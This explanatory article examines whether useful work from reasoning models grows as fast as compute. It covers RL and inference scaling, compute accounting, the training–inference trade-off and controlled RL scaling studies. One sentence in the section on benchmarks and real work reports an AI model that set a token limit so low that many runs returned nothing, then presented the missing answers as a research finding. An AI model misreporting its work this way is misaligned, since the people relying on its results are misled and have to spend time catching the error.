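# Reasoning-model scaling: does useful work grow as fast as compute?

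## What is being scaled, and what would count as useful work

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made the type widely known, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 a few months later. Developers improve such a model by training it more, and users can get better answers by letting it write for longer. Both use more compute, the amount of calculation that computer chips perform. Epoch AI, a research group that collects statistics on the AI industry, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020.

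It is hard to say whether the work people get done with all this compute grows as fast as the compute itself, because both terms are ambiguous. "Compute" can mean one training run or all the computation a company's chips did in a year, and "work" can mean a test score or a report that a manager read and used.

### One problem, three stages

A typical problem in a school mathematics competition is to count the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The answer is 266.

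During pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of text by predicting each next token, a unit of text roughly three quarters of an English word long. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The training text includes textbook chapters on counting, with problems much like this one. Given the problem, the base model (the model as it stands after pre-training) continues the text the way such textbooks usually do. The continuation sometimes contains the right answer, and sometimes uses the right method but omits the last correction, for multiples of 30, and arrives at 299.

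In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts the problem several times and writes out its working each time. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, 266, but does not check the working. In R1's training, according to Epoch AI, only a correct final answer earned a reward. An update then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. Although nobody programs this in, over many thousands of problems the model comes to write longer chains of reasoning, and the longer chains are more often right.

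Inference is running the trained model, whose parameters no longer change. Given the problem, the model might write 300 tokens and answer 266. Or it might write 10,000 and check the result by another route: eight numbers below 30 qualify, the pattern repeats 33 times up to 990, and 991 and 997 bring the total to 266. Inference scaling means using more compute at this stage on the same task, through a longer chain of thought or through many attempts and a vote among them. It helps largely because of the RL training before it. Users who asked the original GPT-4 to think for longer soon ran into sharply diminishing returns, however cleverly they worded the request.

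### Counting compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Generating one token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, as in Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in many large models is only part of the total. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, because calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

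Outsiders can estimate the compute used in a training stage from published details. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning has 14 billion parameters, and its RL training ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. Epoch AI assumed 10,000 tokens per attempt and estimated a total of about 460 million tokens, which implies roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia instead disclosed chip-hours: 140,000 hours on the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the chips averaged 30% of that, the RL stage took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is 6 × 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of about $1 million.

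Those figures span a factor of 15,000, yet all three models scored well on benchmarks, partly because Microsoft and Nvidia had first trained their models on reasoning chains from other companies' reasoning models. Some of the compute behind the scores was therefore used by those other companies, so RL compute alone is a poor guide to how good a model is.

For a whole company the usual measure is a stock of chips in H100-equivalents. OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). To get from FLOP to money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

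cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, strongly affects how much calculation a dollar buys. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training but 5–20% for RL, because RL consists largely of generating tokens, which keeps the chips less busy. On those ranges, a dollar buys about twice as much calculation in pre-training as in RL.

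H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure because they count peak arithmetic, while the speed at which a chip generates tokens often depends on its memory. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Anyone who counts only FLOP will miss that difference or credit it to better models.

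### Logarithmic returns

The charts that OpenAI published with o1 show accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, climbing along a roughly straight line. The horizontal axis, though, is logarithmic: each step along it multiplies compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

so that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same b points. Say b is 10. If the tenfold increase from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP lifts a model from 50 to 60, then reaching 70 takes 10²⁴, and the extra compute for those last ten points is ten times what the previous ten needed.

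Whether this is a bad return depends on whether gains are measured per FLOP or per year. The gain per FLOP falls sharply as compute grows, but the gain per year can stay steady. Compute that grows 3.3-fold a year grows tenfold in just under two years, so the score rises by about five points a year for as long as funding sustains that growth. The gains must eventually slow, since no model can score above 100%.

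### Four quantities that people confuse

News reports about the cost of "training" a model usually refer to the final training run, which produced the version the developer released. Epoch AI's definition leaves out the experimental "derisking runs" that prepare for it.

Research and development (R&D) compute is much larger. It includes those preparatory runs, experiments at every scale, the generation of synthetic training data, and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings gave unusually good data. Final runs probably make up a somewhat higher share of the computation performed than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. The gap between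 final-run and R&D compute matters when reading trends, because a company that uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final runs could triple the compute for those runs by running fewer experiments, without renting more chips.

Inference compute is what a developer spends on running trained models. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which worked from press reports of the company's own projections. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two that year. The categories overlap slightly, because generating synthetic data involves running a trained model, but Denain and Wu count it as R&D.

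Useful work is output that someone accepts and uses, measured in the human hours it would otherwise have taken. Compute records don't measure it, since an hour of chip time spent on a report looks the same in them whether the reader keeps the report or throws it away.

### Why a benchmark score is not useful work

Benchmarks and RL training both favour tasks that a program can grade easily. A program can check instantly whether a maths answer equals 266, but judging whether a video editor cut a scene well takes a skilled person's attention. Epoch AI argued in an early analysis of reasoning models that most paid work is more like video editing than solving maths problems. If so, a rising maths score is weak evidence that models are getting better at that work.

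Benchmark scores can also overstate useful work when the tasks are real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards applied to employees. The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average, but the work on every task would still have needed revision or been discarded. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, and then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models under study. Someone has to spend time catching such errors, and the 65% score does not reflect that time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard,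 including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities.

A model can meet most of the criteria it is graded on and still produce almost no acceptable work. Suppose a task has ten criteria, the reader will accept the result only if it meets all ten, and a model meets each one independently with probability 0.65. The chance of an acceptable result is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1%. At 0.90 per criterion it is 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Real criteria are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern also appears in practice. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of multi-week office projects from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the leading model met every criterion on 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

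The same arithmetic runs the other way for a model that is already reliable, and this is the best reason to doubt that logarithmic returns in score mean poor returns in work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works it out for tasks made of many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error, it completes H steps with probability p^H. The length at which it succeeds half the time is therefore

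H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

If a model gets each step right with independent probability p, the longest task it can finish at least half the time is between 6 and 7 steps at p = 0.90, about 69 at 0.99 and about 693 at 0.999. Going from 64 steps to 128 requires step accuracy to rise from 98.9% to 99.5%, and the next doubling requires only half that rise. Progress therefore appears to slow on a chart of step accuracy even while task length keeps doubling. At low accuracy, even large gains add little length. Improving from 50% to 60% per step takes a model from one step to a little over one.

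Constant accuracy is a strong assumption. In the paper's own experiments, accuracy did not stay constant over a long task, and models can also notice and repair their mistakes, which has the opposite effect. The paper only suggests that task length may track economic value better than accuracy does. But Hong and colleagues did see a model cross one threshold, where the last few points of quality were worth more than all the points before them. They removed a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly handed that job over to AI.

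### An identity for useful work

Epoch AI came close to a formula for useful work in 2025, when it estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It started with about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It used that figure and counts of ChatGPT messages to estimate GPT-5's output at around 19 trillion tokens a day. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, its daily output would equal a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch then blended in another conversion, based on the speed of human thought, and settled on 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

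This is an estimate of capacity, and it holds only for tasks that models can already do. It turns every token into labour, whatever the user wanted, and takes nothing off for results that users discard. Putting in those two deductions gives:

**useful work = inference compute × share spent on productive tasks × share of attempts accepted ÷ compute per human-hour of work attempted**

The equation is true by definition if attempts are weighted by the human hours they represent and each retry counts as another attempt. Productive tasks here exclude consumer use (personal use outside paid work), which may be very valuable to users but replaces no working hours. The last factor is an amount of computation. Epoch's ranges for GPT-5 imply between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per human-hour attempted, which would take an H100 running at a tenth of its peak between 100 seconds and 100 minutes.

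Here is an invented example, with numbers chosen only to show the mechanics.

| Factor | Before | After | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | 1 | 3.4 | × 3.4 |
| Share spent on productive tasks | 30% | 40% | × 1.33 |
| Share of attempts accepted | 40% | 50% | × 1.25 |
| Compute per human-hour attempted | 1 | 2 | ÷ 2 |

Useful work grows about 2.8-fold while compute grows 3.4-fold, even though users moved towards productive tasks and accepted more of the results. Those two changes together multiply useful work by 1.67, but compute per hour doubles, which more than cancels that gain. If compute per hour had stayed flat, useful work would have grown 5.7-fold.

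The two shares cannot exceed 100%, so raising them from 40% and 50% can give a combined one-time gain of at most fivefold. In the long run, whether useful work keeps up with compute therefore depends on compute per human-hour attempted. Efficiency gains push this figure down: the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. But users push it up by switching to models that write longer chains and by handing over harder tasks.

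Training compute is not a term in the identity, but it affects the last two factors, since a better-trained model gets more of its attempts accepted and may need fewer tokens for each. Better training also widens the range of tasks worth attempting, which can make the other numbers look worse. If an engineer delegates a two-day job to a new model after giving the old one only twenty-minute jobs, the share of attempts accepted may well fall and compute per human-hour may rise, even as the engineer gets more done.

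## Theory: dividing compute between training and inference

A developer who wants a model to reach a given standard can train it more or run it for longer on each query. The developer pays for training once but for inference on every query, so the cheaper choice depends on how much people will use the model. Useful work can therefore grow faster than compute, and training runs can grow even when the returns to training have not improved.

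### Exchange rates between training and inference

Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 5% of its attempts, and a program can test each solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A better-trained model that succeeds on 20% of attempts needs 12 to do as well. If each attempt uses the same amount of compute, the extra training saves about three quarters of the inference compute. A developer can also train a small model on more text until it matches a larger one, which reduces the compute needed to generate each token.

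Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made an early measurement of the trade-off between training and inference compute in Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. On a 9×9 board, every tenfold increase in training compute allowed a roughly 15-fold cut in search compute with no loss of strength, until the search covered only a single position. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily, and suggests the likely reason is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

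Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared several techniques and found that the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute depends on the task. For most language tasks, they expected 10 to 100 times more inference to reduce the training needed by a factor of about 10. For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning, 100 to 1,000 times more inference could reduce it by a factor of about 100. Inference can replace much more training where a program can easily check answers, as in coding and formal proofs, but they did not expect many economically important tasks to be like that. They also extended Jones's Hex experiment and found that the rate changed with the level of play. For weak programs, 10 times more training replaced about 40 times more search, but near perfect play, 40 times more training replaced about 13 times more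 search.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord takes both papers to show that about 1,000 times more inference matches 100 times more training. Jones's figure is much lower, because 15 times more inference for each tenfold increase in training comes to 225 times for a hundredfold increase. Ord's figure fits Villalobos and Atkinson better, though it is at the top of their range for reasoning tasks. It is also consistent with their example of AlphaCode, a code-writing system that needed a tenth of the training when given about 30 times more inference. Ord had earlier read the same two papers more loosely in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought, where he treated 10 times more inference as worth between 3 and 10 times more pre-training.

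The choice of figure matters because Ord squares it. He estimates that RL training needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain, so matching 100 times more pre-training would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Starting from Jones's 225 gives about 50,000 times more, and Villalobos and Atkinson's range for reasoning tasks gives 10,000 to 1,000,000 times more.

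Data on newer models are closer to Jones's result. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens to reach a score that models trained with ten times as much compute reached with 111,300, a ratio of about 14. The ratio in FLOP is probably lower than this ratio in tokens, because a model with less training is usually smaller and uses less compute per token.

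### The cheapest split

If a score rises linearly with the logarithm of both training compute, T, and inference compute per query, I, then performance depends on the product Tᵃ × Iᵇ. The exponents a and b measure how much each kind of compute helps. A developer who expects N queries over the model's lifetime wants to minimize total compute, T + N × I, while keeping that product fixed.

Suppose the developer raises T by 1%. Inference per query can then fall by about a/b per cent with no change in performance. The extra training costs 0.01 × T and saves 0.01 × (a/b) × N × I. More training pays for itself as long as the saving exceeds the cost, and the total is smallest where the two are equal:

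**T ÷ (N × I) = a ÷ b**

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reaches the same result and gives an example with equal exponents. A developer who uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could instead use 10 for each, reducing the total from 101 units to 20. The best split would be more lopsided than ten to one only if a/b were below 0.1 or above 10, far outside any of the measured rates.

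Ord equates a 1,000-fold increase in inference with a 100-fold increase in training. That is three tenfold steps for two, so a/b = 1.5, and training should take 60% of lifetime compute and inference 40%. For RL training alone, Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that a tenfold increase is worth about a threefold increase in inference. Threefold is about half of tenfold on a logarithmic scale, so a/b is about 0.5, and a developer with a finished base model should spend one third of the remaining compute on RL and two thirds on inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues in reply to Ord that the data behind this RL ratio are thin and that better algorithms have probably improved it since.

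Together, the two ratios give pre-training half of all compute, inference a third and RL a sixth. Scaling up RL was therefore an efficient use of compute when RL used only about 1% as much as pre-training. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to OpenAI's later model o3 added about 9% to total training compute, for a gain that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens on every query. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord expects developers to settle on a mix of pre-training, RL and inference once they have used up the gains that take little compute.

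The formula depends on three assumptions, none of which holds exactly. The first is that the exponents are constant, but in Hex the implied a/b fell from 1.6 in weak play to about 0.7 near perfect play. The second is that a FLOP costs the same in training and inference. Where prices differ, the formula applies to spending, and because chips do less calculation per dollar when they generate tokens, the best split in FLOP shifts towards training. The third is that the developer knows N in advance. In practice a rival may overtake the model within weeks, and the possibility of low use is a reason to choose a smaller training run.

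Anthropic spent about 1.5 times as much on R&D compute as on inference in 2025. This is weak support for the theory, because R&D compute covers much more than final training runs.

### More use justifies more training

When a model gets more queries, each improvement from training saves inference on all of them, so a larger training run pays off. At fixed performance, the formula implies that the best T grows in proportion to N raised to the power b/(a + b). Here is what happens when the number of queries grows tenfold:

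| a/b | Training share of compute | Training compute | Inference compute per query | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (Ord's reading) | 60% | × 2.5 | ÷ 4.0 | × 2.5 |
| 1.18 (Jones) | 54% | × 2.9 | ÷ 3.5 | × 2.9 |
| 0.5 (RL training only) | 33% | × 4.6 | ÷ 2.2 | × 4.6 |

If each query does the same amount of useful work as before, work grows tenfold while compute grows between 2.5-fold and 4.6-fold. Work grows faster because better training reduces the compute each task needs, which lowers compute per human-hour, the last factor in the identity for useful work. This gain has a limit. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that trading training compute for inference compute works only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A developer may also prefer to keep inference compute per query constant and offer a better model, in which case the optimal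 size of the training run grows tenfold along with demand.

The exponents don't change in any of these cases. Training compute has grown because more people use the model, but an outsider who saw only the larger training runs could easily conclude, wrongly, that training had started to yield more per unit of compute.

### Why models train on so much data

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. Their rule, often called the Chinchilla rule after the model they trained with it, is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The rule doesn't account for inference compute, so developers who expect heavy use have good reason to train a smaller model on more text than it recommends.

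Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, estimated how far they go in an April 2026 blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He assumed that developers spend about equally on pre-training, RL and inference, because when one cost rises as another falls, their sum is usually smallest where the two are equal. For training and inference, this is the formula with a = b. Training on a token takes three times as much computation as generating one, but chips run at perhaps 30% of their training efficiency when they generate text, so the cost per token is about the same for training and inference. The number of parameters cancels out. A model should therefore train on roughly as many tokens as it will later generate for users.

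Pope guessed that a leading model generates 50 million tokens a second and stays in service for two months, or about 200 trillion tokens in total. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, also a guess, the compute-optimal rule gives 2 trillion training tokens. By these estimates, developers train on about 100 times that amount.

Training 100 billion parameters on 200 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same budget would train a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That model would be somewhat better, but it would need ten times as much compute to generate each token. Training the smaller model on 100 times as many tokens per parameter therefore doesn't waste 99% of the compute.

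The factor of 100 could easily be several times too high or too low. Pope reached 50 million tokens a second by guessing 500 million for a whole company and dividing by ten, and dividing by five would double the answer. But published models make a factor of that size plausible. Google trained Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, on 8 trillion tokens, about 44 times the number the rule gives.

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the principle on 106 models with under a billion parameters. They gave each model the same inference budget, so smaller models got more attempts per question. At one training budget, a model with 37 million parameters solved 58% of simple reasoning questions with about 27 attempts per question, while the best model that followed the compute-optimal rule, with 901 million parameters, solved 18% with one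 attempt. A question counted as solved if any attempt was right, so the advantage carries over to real work only where someone or something can pick out the right answer. The experiment supports the direction of Pope's claim but can't confirm a factor of 100 for models thousands of times larger.

### Does RL learn too little per FLOP?

Ord also gives a theoretical reason to expect poor returns from RL in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pre-training, a model learns something from every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Once the model predicts text fairly well, each new token provides only about 3 bits. In RL, a whole attempt gets a single pass or fail. That result provides at most 1 bit, when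 the model passes half the time, and only about 0.08 bits when the pass rate is 1% or 99%.

Attempts at hard maths problems take more than 10,000 tokens, and Ord guesses that attempts at long software tasks take a million. He concludes that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of training compute than next-token prediction. This range is rough, since at 3 bits per token, a factor of 1,000 corresponds to attempts of about 300 tokens, and million-token attempts give a factor of 3 million.

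Even if the handicap is that large, it need not change which split uses the least compute. Suppose RL always provides a ten-thousandth of the information per FLOP. Replacing T with T/10,000 in Tᵃ × Iᵇ multiplies performance by a constant and leaves a/b unchanged. On a logarithmic chart, the RL curve shifts sideways but keeps its slope. The slope falls only if information per FLOP keeps shrinking as training continues, which can happen because attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps, and the slope halves. This could partly explain why RL did poorly in Ord's comparison.

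Bits also differ in value, as Ord acknowledges. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little to a model, whereas the result of an attempt always bears on the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this difference to reply that most of what a model learns in pre-training is irrelevant to any particular task and obscures the part that is relevant. The essay notes that RL often produces large gains within a few hundred steps. RL also beats training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation provides a signal on every token.

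*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experimental test. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. RL raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions, with the same 13 numbers, reached 83%. The RL run made about 90,000 attempts, so its pass-or-fail results could have carried up to 90,000 bits. That is over 400 times what the 13 numbers can hold, so a shortage of information did not limit learning here.

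But 208 bits are too few to teach a model arithmetic. They can only steer it towards skills it already had, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Small updates did worse when there was more to learn. For a maths-specialised Qwen model, full RL training added 22 points on average across six benchmarks, while an update of 196 numbers added 6.5. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) also found that the most extreme ways of shrinking the update limited the gains from RL. The necessary change may still be small relative to the model. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an add-on with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model matched the accuracy of RL-trained models on two maths benchmarks.

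So less information does not reduce useful learning when the base model is already close to having the skill. The shortage matters much more when the model is far from it, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that RL could not teach a model language from scratch. Ord guesses that the shortage will limit the breadth of what models learn. GPT-3 and GPT-4 picked up many abilities that nobody had planned, whereas RL mostly improves performance on the tasks that developers choose to train on. If he is right, extra RL compute will add useful work mainly in fields where developers can build realistic tasks and check results automatically.

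## Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning compute

Controlled experiments can help measure how fast returns to RL shrink in practice, because they change one factor, such as the base model, the tasks or the algorithm, and hold the others fixed. Theory can explain why returns might shrink, but not how fast. Comparing successive released models doesn't settle the question, because developers change all three factors at once. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports the first large-scale controlled study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips.

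### A curve that levels off

Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 maths problems whose answers a program can check. At each training step, the model usually made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, using up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems held back from the set and measured its pass rate, the share of correct answers over 16 attempts at each problem. Runs with more compute repeated the same training problems rather than adding new ones.

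The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)**

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. Cmid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets the steepness, and a higher B means most of the gain comes within a narrower range of compute.

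With invented values of R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.80, B = 1 and Cmid = 1,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 0.50 at 1,000 hours, about 0.75 at 10,000 and 0.79 at 100,000. The first tenfold increase adds about 25 points and the second adds about 5. If B were 2, the model would reach 0.79 after 10,000 hours, but the ceiling would still be 0.80. Between about 300 and 3,000 hours, the curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, much like OpenAI's charts for o1, so a developer who stopped there couldn't tell whether a ceiling was near.

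Khatri and colleagues tested the formula on a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about as many for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, but on older chips. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then let training continue. The fitted curve gave a ceiling of 0.645 for the pass rate, which leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the formula researchers usually fit to pre-training, gave a ceiling of 1.0 on the same data.

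That is a good result for the sigmoid, but the prediction covered only a doubling of compute, late in the run. With the fitted values for that run (B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second 50,000 hours added about a twentieth of the gain. Forecasting from the first 5,000 hours would have been a much harder test.

### What moves the ceiling

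Some changes raise the ceiling and others only get the model there sooner. These are the fitted values for four versions of the team's final training recipe, ScaleRL:

| Version | Ceiling A | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batches of 2,048 attempts instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

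Longer attempts and larger batches both take more than four times as long to reach the halfway point, but they reach higher final performance. A team that chose its recipe from short runs would reject both. Scout passed the small model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute the small model used.

In the early experiments, changing the loss function (the rule that turns the results of attempts into updates) also moved the ceiling, and computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Averaging and rescaling the training signal in different ways mostly changed the speed. The paper is inconsistent about the effects of dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time and of the method for generating new attempts while updates are still under way. According to its abstract, both mainly affect speed, but according to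 later passages, both raised the ceiling.

The team then undid one choice at a time in the finished recipe and retrained for 16,000 hours. Every version ended within about 0.02 of the same ceiling, the margin of error they had estimated from three identical runs. Even the precision fix made little difference once the other improvements were in place. Several of these choices probably fix the same instability, so each one matters a lot in a poor recipe but very little in a good one. Recipes modelled on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Magistral and MiniMax all did worse than ScaleRL, and the DeepSeek one became unstable after 6,000 hours. A developer whose RL has stopped producing gains may therefore have a fixable problem with the recipe.

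### Model size and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked more closely at model size. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems, and found that errors fell as a power law:

**log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)**

L is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong, C is compute, N is the number of parameters and E(N) is a constant for each model size. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies L by the same factor. If the first tenfold increase cuts L from 60% to 50%, the next cuts it to about 42%.

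The slope k(N) is what Tan and colleagues call learning efficiency. It rises with model size but levels off:

**k(N) = Kmax ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)**

Kmax is the highest possible efficiency, and N₀ is the model size at which efficiency is half of Kmax. If N₀ were, for illustration, 8 billion parameters, a model of that size would learn at 50% of the maximum rate, one with 32 billion at 80%, and one with 72 billion at 90%. In the experiments, the gains in efficiency shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. With the same amount of compute, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because it could take more training steps.

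A fit to the Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted the largest Qwen model's learning efficiency well. The same equations also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, although the largest Llama reached only about 50% accuracy on the test problems, compared with 59% for the largest Qwen.

Tan's formula has no ceiling, so predicted errors keep falling towards zero as compute grows. That extrapolation failed in the 100,000-hour run. The two studies seem to describe different phases of training. Tan and colleagues say their results come from the phase of rapid improvement, most of which Khatri and colleagues left out of their fits. The sigmoid is safer for predicting the results of a long run.

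Tan and colleagues also tested whether a developer can reuse problems. They kept the total amount of training fixed while shrinking the set of problems. Repeating a twenty-fifth as many problems 25 times each did no significant harm, but at 100 repetitions the model began to overfit, doing worse on problems it had not seen. A developer with few problems can therefore repeat them many times before performance suffers, at least when the test problems resemble the training ones.

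### Code and planning

Khatri and colleagues trained one model on maths and code together and fitted a separate curve to each subject. The curves had similar ceilings, at 0.595 for maths and 0.615 for code, but the maths curve was steeper, with a steepness parameter of 2.05 compared with 1.09 for code. With these values, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about 9 times as much compute in maths and about 56 times as much in code. Gains in code therefore start to slow earlier but continue over a much wider range of compute.

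Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a straight line on a logarithmic axis. They trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and then trained on to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Up to step 200 the two curves were hard to tell apart. After that, scores for the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while scores for the one trained on maths and code began to level off, as the sigmoid predicts. Forecasts were good for maths and for the average score, but less reliable for coding and planning benchmarks.

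The 2026 results therefore differ on whether a ceiling appears in practice. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a plausible reason, which is that the sigmoid flattens only after very long training, and shorter runs can't determine where. The study instead uses the straight line for the stretch before saturation. It also found that the better a model predicts text after pre-training, the better it performs after RL. This is consistent with Scout's higher ceiling, and it means a ceiling measured on one base model is weak evidence about the ceiling of another.

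### Why a plateau need not be a limit on ability

The curves level off partly because the RL update depends on the difference between successful and failed attempts at the same problem. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. As training goes on, the model masters more of the problems, and the rest are increasingly ones it never solves. It therefore eventually stops learning from a fixed set of tasks, even if it could still learn a great deal from others.

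Suppose a developer has three sets of tasks, and each harder set needs ten times as much compute to reach its halfway point. The first has the values of the earlier example and the other two differ only in Cmid. The pass rates would be:

| GPU-hours | Easy set | Medium set | Hard set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

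Progress on the easy set has almost stopped by the last row, but the average has gained 18 points with each tenfold increase in compute. A series of saturating curves can add up to a steady logarithmic gain. Each further gain of the same size still takes ten times as much compute, but the average can keep rising after the easy set levels off.

The choice of measure also matters. A pass rate has to flatten as it nears 100%, and an agent can keep improving in ways that its raw score doesn't show. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing agents and compared two ways of scoring them. The average game score was hard to extrapolate. Elo, the rating system from chess, worked much better when they compared every pair of agents on the same game levels. It rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game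 and by 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, each tenfold increase would produce an agent that beats the previous one in about four out of five comparisons. These were not language models, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL environment follows such a law.

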